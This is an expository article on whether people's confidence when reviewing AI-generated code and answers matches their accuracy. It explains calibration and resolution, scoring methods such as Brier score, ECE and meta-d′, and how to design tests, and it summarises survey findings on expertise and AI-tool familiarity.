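# Calibrated confidence in human judgement of AI output: accuracy, expertise and familiarity with AI tools

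## What a reviewer's confidence is, and what it should follow

People's confidence is calibrated when it matches how often their judgements are right. Psychologists have collected confidence ratings since their discipline began, and some early results still hold up. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, cite the experimenter Henmon, who found that confidence and accuracy rise together on the whole but that "the degree of confidence is not a reliable index of accuracy". The subject has a new application now that many people spend part of their working day checking code, answers, images and analyses produced by AI. They usually have some sense of how sure they are, but whether that sense deserves any weight is an empirical question.

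Suppose two people approve the same function, a few dozen lines that an AI assistant wrote to merge customer records, and each is 90% sure it is correct. One has programmed for ten years. The other writes little code but has used a chatbot every day for a year. Each person's figure is justified if about nine in ten of the verdicts they give at 90% are right. Their experience may be a reason to expect good judgement, but it doesn't directly justify the figure. Finding that this one function works would also settle very little, since a coin toss would have approved it half the time.

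A reviewer is anyone who judges a piece of AI output, whether or not reviewing is their job. The verdict is the decision on one item (correct or incorrect, accept or reject), and stated confidence is the reviewer's own rating of how likely that verdict is to be right. Fleming and Lau also treat confidence as the probability that a judgement already made is correct. Anyone can check a confidence of 0.7 by comparing it with the share of judgements that were right, whereas a "4" on a rating scale means little outside the experiment that used it. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* repeats an old observation that some people are nearly always fairly confident and others seldom are. Two reviewers who give the same figure may therefore feel quite different degrees of certainty. A probability scale does not remove that difference, but it does expose it once there are enough verdicts to compare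 stated confidence with accuracy.

### Confidence in oneself, in the tool and in one's ability to judge

Stated confidence is easy to confuse with three broader self-ratings. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked knowledge workers to rate, on five-point scales, how confident they were that they could do a task without generative AI (solo confidence), that generative AI could do it (tool confidence), and that they could evaluate the AI's output for it in their normal work (evaluation confidence).

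The ten-year programmer might answer 5, 3 and 4, because she could have written the merge herself, has seen the assistant make mistakes, and knows where such code tends to break. The chatbot user might answer 2, 5 and 4, because he could not have written it, has rarely seen the tool fail, and expects he would notice if something went wrong. Their evaluation confidence is the same, but hers rests on knowledge of the code and his on the tool's record as he remembers it. Only her grounds still justify that confidence when the assistant produces something plausible but wrong.

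Solo confidence also need not match evaluation confidence. Some work, such as a sudoku, is far easier to check than to produce, so a person who could not do the task may still judge the result well. Conversely, a capable programmer can struggle to judge two thousand lines written in somebody else's style. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) found that solo and tool confidence were uncorrelated among researchers who program, so more of one did not mean less of the other.

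All of these ratings should refer to a specific task. Almost all of the 43 software engineering students surveyed in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) reported high confidence in their independent programming, yet nearly half had no experience with the web technologies their project required. Their general confidence in programming would have been a poor guide to how they would judge AI-written code for that project.

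Evaluation confidence is the rating closest to stated confidence, but it describes a kind of task, while stated confidence should vary from item to item. A reviewer can rate herself 5 out of 5 at evaluating database code and still be right to be only 60% sure about a particular function. The two ratings also differ in timing. *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, a review of 83 studies, treats ratings of a choice already made and predictions of later performance as different judgements, which draw on different cognitive resources and should not be used in place of one another.

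There is some reason to doubt people's ratings of their own judging ability. Double (2025), in *Survey measures of metacognitive monitoring are often false*, gave 179 adults a questionnaire with items such as "I tend to be accurate in my self-assessments". He compared their scores with how closely their confidence followed their accuracy on two tasks: judging which of two boxes held more dots, and solving abstract reasoning puzzles, for which only 87 participants gave confidence ratings. Among people who rated themselves higher, confidence followed accuracy slightly less closely, with correlations of −0.15 on the dots and −0.23 on the puzzles. Measures that control better for task performance and for a general habit of high confidence, which Double could compute only for the dots, showed no relation. The cautious reading is that self-rated ability had next to no relation to real ability,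 rather than a negative one. Neither task involved AI, and the questionnaire asked about life in general, where Lee and colleagues asked about one task, so the result is only a warning about evaluation confidence.

### Calibration and resolution

A reviewer's "90% sure it is correct" is meaningful only if someone has said what counts as correct. The same is true of a forecast that gives a 70% chance of rain. *What does "Chance of Rain" really mean?* (Marsh, 2007) explains that the US National Weather Service defines rain as at least a hundredth of an inch at a particular point over a stated period. For a reviewer, correct might mean that the function passes its tests, or that it also handles empty records and two customers who share a name. Two reviewers with different standards can disagree about whether the code is correct without either misjudging it.

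One dry day does not prove a forecaster wrong if she gave a 70% chance of rain. Checking her calibration requires counting how often it rained across all the days on which she said 70%. She is calibrated at that level if it rained on about 70 in every 100 of those days, and overconfident about rain if it rained on only 50. Similarly, reviewers are calibrated when their stated confidence matches the share of their verdicts that are right, and overconfident when their average stated confidence is higher than that share.

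Calibrated confidence can still be useless. Suppose it rains on three days in ten, and a forecaster says "30%" every morning of the year. He is calibrated, but his forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. He lacks resolution, which for a reviewer means how well confidence separates right verdicts from wrong ones. Another forecaster might say 10% before every wet day and 90% before every dry one. Her calibration is terrible, but a listener who noticed the pattern could tell which days would be wet. According to JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide to the field, a system whose forecasts are wrong still has resolution if it separates one type of outcome from another.

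Fleming and Lau give the example of a person who answers 60% of the questions on a general knowledge test correctly. She rates every right answer as 90% likely to be right and every wrong answer as 80% likely. Her average confidence is 86%, 26 points too high, but her ratings still separate all her right answers from her wrong ones.

Zhu and Ebert, writing about weather forecasts, note that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration (which they call reliability) but cannot improve resolution. Similarly, a manager with good records can learn to read one reviewer's "90%" as 80%, but if the reviewer says 90% about everything, she can't use those ratings to decide which verdicts to recheck.

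Suppose the two reviewers each judge 100 functions. The programmer says she is 90% confident every time and is right on 90. The chatbot user says 90% for 50 of them and gets 40 right, and says 60% for the other 50 and gets 25 right. He is overconfident, because his confidence averages 75% and he is right only 65% of the time. But a colleague who rechecked only the 50 verdicts he was less sure of would recheck 25 of his 35 mistakes, whereas the programmer's confidence gives no clue to where her ten mistakes are. She is still much the better reviewer because she is right far more often. Accuracy is separate from both calibration and resolution, and even a poor reviewer is perfectly calibrated if he says 65% and is right 65% of the time.

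It also matters whether people rate each item or give one estimate at the end. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* describes calibration for both methods. With a single estimate, someone who believes she got 75% of the items right, and did, is calibrated. Such an estimate has no resolution to measure because it does not distinguish between items. Fleming and Lau add that when a person's overall estimate is wrong, it cannot show whether he overestimates himself or cannot tell his good answers from his bad ones. Separating the two requires item-by-item ratings and scores designed for the purpose.

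### Expertise, familiarity, literacy and trust

"Experience" is too loose a word for how the programmer and the chatbot user differ in background. Domain expertise is knowledge of the output's subject and practice in it, here programming. Tool familiarity is how much a person has used AI tools. AI literacy is what a person knows about how AI systems work and fail, and trust in a tool is an attitude towards it. A person can easily have one of these without the others. The chatbot user may use the tool every day without knowing why a language model sometimes invents a library that does not exist. A machine-learning engineer who understands the reason may distrust chatbots and rarely use them.

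Researchers measure these things in different ways that are not interchangeable. O'Brien and colleagues counted years of programming. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people how often they used generative AI and, separately, how good they thought they were at working with it. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) asked participants how much they had used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and then gave them a six-item trust survey with statements such as "I trust GitHub Copilot's output". Lee and colleagues measured general trust in generative AI separately from confidence that it could do a given task. So a finding that confidence rises with years of programming implies nothing about people who have chatted with a model every day for a year. Frequency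 of use measures how often people saw AI output, but not how often they later learned that it was wrong, which is what could teach them to judge it.

Self-report is another problem, especially for AI literacy, which researchers usually measure that way. People with a high opinion of their abilities will tend to score high on both the literacy questionnaire and the confidence scale, so a correlation between the two may partly reflect that opinion. Similarly, Double found that people who rated their own self-monitoring highly were also more confident on the dot task, with a correlation of 0.30, but were no more accurate.

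### Whether it is right, how I did, and whether an AI made it

A questionnaire can ask "how sure are you?" about three different judgements of AI output. Someone who used a chatbot to write a function can judge whether the function is correct, or how well he did on the whole job with the chatbot's help. If a stranger shows him a function, he can also judge whether an AI wrote it. Testing the function settles the first question, grading the finished work settles the second, and only knowing how the function was produced settles the third. Knowing that an AI wrote a function doesn't show whether it is any good, because people and AI both write good and bad code.

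Reviewers also use different evidence for each judgement. To judge correctness, they can run the function or compare it with what the client asked for. To estimate their own performance, they may rely on how smoothly the work went and how complete the product looks. To guess authorship, they rely on style. There is no strong reason to expect someone whose confidence is well calibrated for one of these judgements to be well calibrated for another, so a study of one cannot replace a study of the others.

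An experiment by Colombatto and colleagues shows how much the first two can differ. Participants planned events such as a staff retreat or a camping trip, some with a ChatGPT plan to consult. In the 300-person study that assigned advice at random, those who received it ended up more confident in the AI and in their own planning. The researchers had deleted one key step from each AI-written plan. Participants who chose to obtain the advice or relied on it wrote more detailed plans, but did not check the text thoroughly and missed key information. Confidence in "how I did" can evidently rise without anyone having inspected the output. The experiment does not show how sure the same people would have been of a verdict on the AI's text, because the confidence questions were about planning the event and about the AI's information in general. Asking them whether the plan was complete might have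 prompted them to look for the missing step.

### Why miscalibration matters

People act on their confidence. A reviewer who feels sure stops checking, while one who feels unsure runs another test, asks a colleague or defers to the AI. Reliance means acting on the AI's output. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting correct output. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) distinguish reliance, which is behaviour, from trust, which is a feeling people report. They note that more reported trust does not necessarily lead to better reliance.

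They also sort single judgements by confidence and correctness. Confidence fits when a person is confident and right or unsure and wrong, and doesn't fit when he is confident and wrong or unsure and right. For a reviewer, the harm from a poor fit depends on the verdict. Too much confidence in a mistaken approval lets a faulty function through, while too much confidence in a mistaken rejection throws away good work. Too little confidence in a sound approval leads only to some needless checking. Too little confidence in a sound rejection may do the most harm of the four, because the reviewer has spotted the fault and then lets the AI persuade him otherwise.

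Ma and colleagues tested the link with 94 online participants, who used eight facts about a person to guess whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 20 cases, participants gave an answer and a confidence between 50% and 100%, saw an AI prediction, and then made a final decision. Those whose confidence matched their accuracy less closely made more wrong final decisions, both when the AI was wrong (a correlation of 0.34) and when it was right (0.40). Participants were rating confidence in their own first answer, before seeing any AI output, which is related to a reviewer's confidence in a verdict but not the same. Skill may also explain part of the link. Someone who is bad at guessing incomes but as confident as everyone else will have a larger gap between confidence and accuracy, and will also make more wrong final decisions, without the gap causing them.

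Evidence from ordinary work is even weaker, though it supports the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues surveyed knowledge workers, who reported less critical thinking on tasks where they had more confidence in the AI, and more where they had more confidence in themselves. The workers were judging their own effort, and nobody checked the quality of the output.

Other people also act on a reviewer's confidence. A team might put any function a reviewer approves with 90% confidence straight into use and give the rest a second look. Suppose all the verdicts in the earlier example were approvals. The chatbot user would send 50 functions straight into use, and ten of them would be faulty when the team expected five. The programmer would send all 100 of hers into use without a second look, and ten would be faulty, the number her confidence implied.

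## Measuring whether a reviewer's confidence is calibrated

To tell whether a reviewer is calibrated, we need to know which of her verdicts were right as well as how confident she was. O'Brien and colleagues asked researchers how confident they were in their evaluation of AI-written code, but the code can't be tested through a survey, so the answers don't show whether that confidence was justified.

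To test calibration properly, the tester chooses items with known answers, mixes correct and faulty output, asks the reviewer for a verdict and a probability on each item before giving any feedback, and scores the results.

### Running the test

The tester first has to settle what counts as correct. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are lines of code stating what must be true of a function's result. An assertion was incorrect if it raised an error for at least one result that met the function's written description, so correctness did not depend on anyone's opinion. Three of the researchers still checked every item independently, and dropped three functions because the original code was ambiguous.

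Many kinds of output have no such mechanical test. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026), which compares an automated proof checker with human judges, uses three labels: fully correct, correct apart from style or notation, and substantively wrong. It also accepts valid proofs that differ from the reference solution. The study had two people label proofs and measured how often they agreed, which is sensible because a reviewer can't be expected to match the answer key every time if experts disagree about one item in ten.

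The set must contain faulty items, because a reviewer who approves everything would get a perfect score on a set without any. Kaufman and colleagues used mistakes that language models had made, pairing one correct and one incorrect assertion with each of 26 functions. Testers can instead plant mistakes, known as seeded errors. *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that rates teaching videos, planted errors in the system's output and asked experts whether they agreed with it. Seeding lets the tester choose the number and kind of errors, but planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the AI's own.

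Reviewers should know that some items may be faulty, but not how many. Telling them that exactly half are wrong gives them information they wouldn't have at work, and lets them adjust their later verdicts to reach the right total.

For each item, the reviewer then gives a verdict and the probability that it is right. An older study, *The Effects of Gender and Instructions*, illustrates the format with a general knowledge question: which is longer, the Suez Canal or the Panama Canal, and how likely is your answer to be correct? With only two possible answers, 50% means guessing. A reviewer who thinks her verdict is only 30% likely to be right should give the opposite verdict and say 70%. Ma and colleagues, whose scale started at 50%, told their participants so. A scale starting at zero can cause confusion, since some people will use 0% to mean "no idea".

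The 50% mark also makes an "unsure" button unnecessary. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 adults to tell real photographs, of damaged goods and the like, from AI-generated ones. Participants could press an "unsure" button, and did so in 5.4% of trials. The researchers left these trials out when calculating accuracy, which is defensible but removes the cases in which people were least confident.

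The tester should withhold feedback until the end, because a reviewer who learns that her last three verdicts were wrong will become less confident about the fourth. The tester should also ask for each verdict directly rather than infer it from what the reviewer does next. The experts in *EduPanel* disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, but they revised only 21% of their own ratings where there was a planted error, compared with 17% where the AI was correct. From the revisions alone, a tester would have concluded that the experts could barely tell planted errors from correct AI output.

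### Scoring 100 verdicts

Suppose a reviewer checks 100 answers from an AI system, of which 70 are correct and 30 are faulty. She says she is 90% sure of 60 of her verdicts and 60% sure of the other 40.

| Stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 42 | 18 | 70% |
| 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 | 60% |
| All | 100 | 66 | 34 | 66% |

The simplest score is overconfidence:

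overconfidence = mean stated confidence − share of verdicts right

Her mean confidence is (60 × 0.9 + 40 × 0.6) / 100 = 0.78 and her accuracy is 0.66, so she is overconfident by 0.78 − 0.66 = 0.12. A negative difference would mean she was underconfident.

This score can miss errors that cancel out. Someone who is 10 points too confident on half the items and 10 points too unsure on the rest scores zero. Expected calibration error (ECE) avoids the problem by sorting verdicts into groups of similar confidence and ignoring the direction of each group's error. With nₖ verdicts in group k, out of N in total:

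ECE = Σ (nₖ / N) × |share rightₖ − mean confidenceₖ|

Her 90% group is off by 20 points and her 60% group is exactly right, so her ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. This equals her overconfidence because she was not underconfident in either group. Ma and colleagues use the same formula and describe the reliability diagram that usually goes with it, a graph of accuracy against confidence. Calibrated groups fall on the diagonal, so her 60% group would be on the line and her 90% group well below it.

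But a reviewer could get a perfect ECE by saying 66% about everything, provided she was right 66% of the time. The Brier score is harder to game. If pᵢ is the confidence in verdict i, and yᵢ is 1 when that verdict is right and 0 when it is wrong:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower score is better, and reviewers can't expect to improve theirs by stating a probability they don't believe. At 90% confidence, a right verdict adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60%, the figures are 0.16 and 0.36. Her total is 24.6, which gives a Brier score of 0.246. That is slightly better than the 0.25 she would have scored by saying 50% every time, but worse than the 0.224 she would have scored by saying 66% every time. However, she could only have chosen 66% if she already knew her own accuracy.

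Fleming and Lau set out a standard way of splitting the Brier score into three parts, which shows where the score comes from:

Brier score = uncertainty + calibration − resolution

- uncertainty = share right × (1 − share right), using all the verdicts
- calibration = Σ (nₖ / N) × (mean confidenceₖ − share rightₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (share rightₖ − overall share right)²

The calibration term measures miscalibration, so a large value is bad. Her score breaks down as 0.2244 + 0.0240 − 0.0024 = 0.246.

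*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* shows that the last two terms are differences between Brier scores, which makes them easier to interpret. Suppose a manager replaces each of her ratings with the share of verdicts at that level that were right, so that "90%" becomes 70% and "60%" stays as it is. Her score would fall from 0.246 to 0.222, and that improvement of 0.024 is the calibration term. The corrected ratings would score only 0.0024 better than a constant rating of 66%, and that difference is the resolution term.

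The area under the curve also measures resolution. It is the chance that she was more confident in a randomly chosen right verdict than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Her 66 right and 34 wrong verdicts form 66 × 34 = 2,244 pairs. She was more confident in the right verdict in 42 × 16 = 672 of them and equally confident in 1,140, so the area is (672 + 1,140/2) / 2,244, or about 0.55. A reviewer whose confidence is unrelated to whether she is right scores 0.5, and one who is always more confident when right scores 1.

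The curve plots the share of right verdicts above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong verdicts above it, with one point for each cut-off. She used only two confidence levels, so there is only one point to plot, with 64% of her right verdicts and 53% of her wrong ones marked confident. Psychologists call this the type 2 curve, to distinguish it from a curve for the verdicts themselves, and call the area under it AUROC2.

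The area depends only on the order of the ratings, so a perfect score is possible even with massive overconfidence, as *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) points out. In theory, the area is also unaffected by a general preference for high or low ratings, an advantage that *Measuring metacognitive performance* stresses. But Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, recoded people's ratings to make them look more or less confident and found that the area tended to be larger when average confidence was higher.

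### Correct and faulty answers separately

All of these scores count how many verdicts were right without distinguishing acceptances from rejections. Suppose the reviewer's 66 right verdicts came from accepting 56 of the 70 correct answers and rejecting only 10 of the 30 faulty ones. She would have been right 70 times if she had accepted every answer without reading it.

Ma and colleagues measure over-reliance as the share of final decisions that are wrong when the AI's advice is wrong, and under-reliance as the share that are wrong when the advice is right. By analogy, the reviewer's over-reliance is 20 / 30, or 67%, because she accepts 20 of the 30 faulty answers, and her under-reliance is 14 / 70, or 20%, because she rejects 14 of the 70 correct ones. Her accuracy of 66% and ECE of 0.12 don't show this imbalance.

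Real reviewers show the same pattern. The programmers in Kaufman and colleagues' study recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones. Their confidence averaged about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly. The experts in *EduPanel* missed more than half of the planted errors but wrongly objected to only 10% of the correct output.

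Overconfidence calculated for faulty items alone is easy to misread. Suppose a reviewer knows that 70% of answers are correct but can't tell which, so he accepts them all with 70% confidence. He is perfectly calibrated overall, yet he is 70% confident in every faulty answer he accepts. Reviewers don't know whether an item is faulty when they judge it, so it is unfair to expect them to be calibrated on faulty and correct items separately. It is fairer to compare confidence with accuracy separately for acceptances and rejections, because reviewers know which verdict they gave. Suppose another reviewer is right on 56 of her 76 acceptances (74%) and 10 of her 24 rejections (42%), and her confidence averages 78% for both. She is overconfident by 4 percentage points when she accepts an answer and by 36 when she rejects one.

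### Separating self-knowledge from skill

A low area under the curve doesn't prove that a reviewer has poor insight into her own judgement. Someone who guesses every verdict cannot know which guesses were lucky, so her confidence has nothing to work with. A standard measure of skill at the task itself is d′ ("d-prime"), which psychologists calculate from the share of correct answers accepted and the share of faulty answers accepted:

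d′ = z(correct answers accepted) − z(faulty answers accepted)

Here z converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. The reviewer's d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.67), or about 0.41. A d′ of zero would mean she could not tell correct answers from faulty ones. A reviewer who accepted 84% of the correct answers and 16% of the faulty ones would score 2.

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, introduced meta-d′ to take skill into account. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce the observed pattern of confidence if the person used all the evidence behind her verdicts when rating them. The two measures are in the same units, so researchers can divide meta-d′ by d′. Fleming and Lau interpret a ratio of 1 as ideal, and a ratio of 0.7 as a loss of 30% of the evidence between the decision and the rating.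 Maniscalco and Lau's own participants, in a visual task, came close to the ideal but fell significantly short of it. Later, in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, they extended the method to each kind of response separately, which would suit reviewers whose acceptances and rejections rest on different evidence.

The meta-d′ ratio is largely unaffected by task difficulty, as its inventors intended, but it is unreliable for individuals. Rahnev compared 17 measures on large sets of two-choice experiments. The area under the curve was about 2.3 standard deviations higher on easy tasks than on hard ones, while the ratio was only about 0.2 lower. However, the ratio poorly predicted the same person's score on another day. Its reliability between days was 0.16 with 50 trials and 0.42 with 400, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Average confidence had a reliability above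 0.86 regardless of the number of trials. People's general level of confidence is apparently stable, but their measured ability to tell good judgements from bad ones varies considerably from day to day. The model behind meta-d′ also assumes that items are of roughly constant difficulty, which is not the case in a normal day's reviewing. For both reasons, the ratio is better suited to research than to ranking the members of a team.

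### How the measurement goes wrong

Many studies ask for a rating from 1 to 7 and convert it to a probability afterwards. Tan and colleagues used the rule p = 0.5 + (c − 1) / 12 for a rating of c, so 1 becomes 50% and 7 becomes 100%. Their participants' average rating was 5.18, which converts to 85%. Accuracy was 65%, and the reported calibration error was 0.20. The researchers labelled 1 as guessing and 7 as completely certain, so the ends of the scale are reasonable, but the equal steps between them are an assumption. A participant who chose 5 may have meant 70%, not the 83% given by the rule, in which case part of the measured overconfidence comes from the rule. Tan and colleagues also call this confidence well calibrated, citing a rise in accuracy from about 30% at a rating of 2 to 82% at a rating of 7. That rise is evidence of resolution, which does not depend on the rule because any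 rule that keeps the ratings in order gives the same area under the curve.

Kaufman and colleagues did not convert their confidence ratings to probabilities. This doesn't affect their finding that confidence was the same for right and wrong verdicts, but it leaves the size of the overconfidence they report in their title uncertain. Accuracy across both kinds of assertion was about 61%. A rating of 4 out of 5 would imply overconfidence of about 19 percentage points if it means 80%, or about 29 points if it means 90%, as it would on a scale from guessing to certainty. Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by asking reviewers for a probability instead of a rating.

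Small samples are a more common weakness. For n verdicts of which a share s is right, the 95% margin of error is roughly 1.96 × √(s(1 − s) / n). With 60 verdicts at 70%, that is about 12 points. The reviewer's true accuracy when she says 90% could plausibly be from 58% to 82%, which is enough to call her overconfident at that level. It is not enough to show that she has any resolution, because the difference in accuracy between her two groups is 10 points, with a margin of about 19. The margin is also wide for faulty answers, which are usually the scarcest items in a test and the ones that matter most. She rejected 10 of 30, and that rate has a margin of 17 points.

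ECE has a further problem with small samples, because it counts chance errors in either direction as miscalibration. A perfectly calibrated reviewer who gives ten verdicts at 70% confidence and ten at 90% will have an ECE of about 0.09 on average, through chance alone. Ma and colleagues and Tan and colleagues each used 20 items per person, while Kaufman and colleagues used ten because participants in their pilot lost attention after that. Samples of this size can support a conclusion about a whole group, but they provide little evidence about any one member.

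The parts of the Brier score have a similar problem. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* notes that researchers often have to round the ratings to calculate these parts, and that the resulting estimates are biased. *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* adds that these estimates make recalibration look more useful than it will be, because the correction fits chance variation in the sample it came from. Testers should therefore try a correction to a reviewer's ratings on new verdicts before relying on it. Rahnev recommends at least 100 trials per person for measures of resolution. Scores from odd and even trials correlated at only 0.42 on average with 50 trials, but at 0.86 with 100.

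A single rating for a whole session gives even less information. If the reviewer's only rating had been an estimate at the end that she got 78 out of 100 right, the tester could calculate her 12 points of overconfidence but couldn't tell that they all came from the verdicts she was surest about.

The mix of items can also distort the result. Test sets often contain equal numbers of correct and faulty items, because that gives the most information about both, but few people would keep using a tool that was wrong half the time. Even if the reviewer always accepts 80% of correct answers and rejects a third of faulty ones, with an average confidence of 78%, her scores depend heavily on the mix.

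| Answers that are correct | Verdicts right | Overconfidence | Acceptances right | Rejections right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 57% | 21 points | 55% | 63% |
| 70% | 66% | 12 points | 74% | 42% |
| 95% | 78% | 0 points | 96% | 8% |

The same reviewer looks badly overconfident in a balanced test and perfectly calibrated in a job where the AI is nearly always correct. In that job, she would still accept two thirds of the faulty answers, and more than nine in ten of the answers she rejected would be correct.

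A tester who knows the real mix can correct for this by weighting the items. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* uses a balanced sample but records how likely each response was to enter it, so that the results can represent the full set of responses. If half the test items are faulty but only 5% of items in real work are, each correct item should count 0.95 / 0.5 = 1.9 times and each faulty one 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1 times. With weights for work that is 90% correct, the accuracy of Kaufman and colleagues' programmers would be about 71% instead of 61%. The correction assumes that people judge each item the same way whatever the mix. It will overstate how well reviewers perform if they stop looking carefully when faulty items are rare.

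### Testing whether expertise or familiarity matters

Suppose a company wants to know whether employees who use AI tools every day are better calibrated. A correlation between use and confidence would show only that frequent users feel surer, which is justified if they are also right more often. The company needs to model accuracy and confidence separately, using the same predictors:

log-odds(verdict right) = a₀ + a₁ × familiarity + person + item

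confidence = b₀ + b₁ × familiarity + person + item

The person and item terms account for some people being better or more confident than others, and for some items being harder. Kaufman and colleagues used models of this type, called mixed-effects models, for accuracy, confidence and response time. Domain expertise should go into the same equations as tool familiarity. Otherwise, if the best programmers also use AI the most, the company could credit the tool with skills those programmers learned from programming.

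If frequent users are 80% sure and right 70% of the time, while occasional users are 70% sure and right 60% of the time, familiarity is associated with higher confidence and higher accuracy, but overconfidence is 10 points in both groups. If frequent users are more confident but no more accurate, they are more overconfident. The coefficients a₁ and b₁ are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. A simpler method is to use stated confidence minus correctness as the outcome, where correctness is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The average of this difference is overconfidence, so modelling it shows directly whether overconfidence changes with familiarity.

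Resolution needs another model, which tests whether familiarity changes the link between confidence and accuracy:

log-odds(verdict right) = c₀ + c₁ × confidence + c₂ × familiarity + c₃ × (confidence × familiarity) + person + item

The key term is c₃, which is positive when a given rise in confidence goes with a larger rise in accuracy among frequent users than among occasional users. For example, occasional users might be right 60% of the time whether they report 60% or 90% confidence, while frequent users are right 60% of the time at 60% confidence and 85% of the time at 90%. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reverses the regression for AI models, predicting confidence from correctness while adjusting for factors such as the strength of the evidence in each case. This also works for people, with an interaction between correctness and familiarity.

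*Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?* notes that the area under the curve does not control for task performance, so people who are only better at the task can appear to have better self-knowledge. Overconfidence also varies with difficulty, a pattern known as the hard-easy effect. Whether to adjust for skill depends on the purpose. A manager deciding whose ratings to use can rely on the experts' better resolution without adjusting for skill, whatever its cause. A researcher who wants to know whether expertise improves self-knowledge needs the meta-d′ ratio, or items that are equally hard for both groups.

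The number of people also limits what a study can find, since each person has only one level of experience however many items they judge. Kaufman and colleagues found no evidence that programming experience, skill in Python, practice in writing assertions or use of language models predicted accuracy. But with 86 participants, a correlation is uncertain by about 0.2 either way, and ten items measure each person's accuracy only roughly, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The result also doesn't show whether experience affects calibration. If the more experienced programmers were as accurate as the others but more confident, they were more overconfident.

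## What reviewers' self-rated certainty is associated with

A survey can show what reviewers' certainty is associated with, but not whether they are right. O'Brien and colleagues ran the most detailed survey on AI-written code between 10 July and 25 August 2025. Each of the 527 respondents, all researchers who program, described one recent task for which they used their main AI tool, how they used it, and how they decided that the output was acceptable. They then rated their solo, tool and evaluation confidence for that task from 1 ("not at all confident") to 5 ("extremely confident").

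Nearly all respondents worked in the United States, mostly at universities, and about 40% were student research assistants. The median respondent had programmed for six years. Most named ChatGPT as their main tool, and few used agents that can run and repair their own code. The typical respondent had asked a chatbot for a piece of code and then decided whether to keep it.

### How the researchers checked the code

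506 of the accounts gave enough detail for O'Brien and colleagues to sort them by task and type of check. Of these respondents, 52.8% said they ran the code. Fewer said they inspected its output (22.5%), read the code (19.4%), looked at a plot it produced (16.2%) or relied on their own knowledge or intuition (11.1%). Only 2.8% described automated tests, and 2.0% said they asked another person to look. About half described a single check.

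How much such a check proves depends on the task. Someone who wants thicker lines on a graph can confirm the change by looking at the graph, and one respondent called this kind of work "literally visually validated". But a function that merges customer records can run without an error and still drop every customer who has no postcode. To catch mistakes like this, one respondent made two small data files for which the right answer was obvious and ran the code on them.

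That respondent had evidence that did not come from the AI. O'Brien and colleagues think a check's independence from the AI matters more than its formality. A hand calculation, an older program or a colleague provides an independent comparison, while looking over the output or asking the same AI to explain itself does not. Independent checks were uncommon, with 7.5% of respondents comparing the output with a known result and 1.2% doing the mathematics by hand.

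Experienced programmers described much the same checks as beginners, and about as many (the correlation between experience and number of checks was −0.03). They may still have checked better, since "I looked at the output" could come from a beginner who sees that the table has filled up or from an experienced programmer who notices that it has forty rows too many.

### What evaluation confidence rose with

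Reviewers with more experience tended to be more confident, though the association was weaker than one might expect. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.

| Measures compared | Correlation | Shared variation |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation confidence and programming experience | 0.17 | 3% |
| Evaluation confidence and number of checks | 0.05 | under 1% |
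| Evaluation confidence and solo confidence | 0.30 | 9% |
| Evaluation confidence and tool confidence | 0.33 | 11% |
| Solo confidence and programming experience | 0.28 | 8% |
| Tool confidence and programming experience | −0.01 | 0% |
| Solo confidence and tool confidence | 0.02 | 0% |

A correlation of 0.17 is small. If the ratings followed bell curves, the more experienced of two randomly chosen researchers would be the more confident one only about 55% of the time. For tool confidence, the figure would be about 61%. Solo and tool confidence were unrelated to each other, so the shares of variation in evaluation confidence that they account for nearly add up, to a total of about 20%. The other 80% comes from other factors, including the task, how people use a five-point scale and perhaps how well they checked.

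The first example fits this pattern, since the programmer's confidence in evaluating the output rested on her own skill and the chatbot user's rested on his trust in the tool. In the survey, people with less than about four years of experience tended to rate the tool above themselves, while people with more experience tended to rate themselves above the tool. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that beginners use AI for work they couldn't do alone, while experienced programmers use it to save time.

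Solo and tool confidence were not correlated, which suggests that the other correlations don't simply reflect a habit of giving high ratings to everything. Such a habit could still exist if something else cancelled out its effect, for example if people who doubt themselves tend to trust the tool more.

The wording of the questions also matters. In *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) put the same three items to 891 college students in the United States and Türkiye, but asked about working with generative AI in general rather than on one task. The three ratings loaded on a single factor, and their loadings imply a correlation of about 0.43 between solo and tool confidence. Akgun and Toker think people asked about a general tendency answer from one overall sense of being capable with AI. The samples differ too, so the wording may not explain the whole difference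 between the studies.

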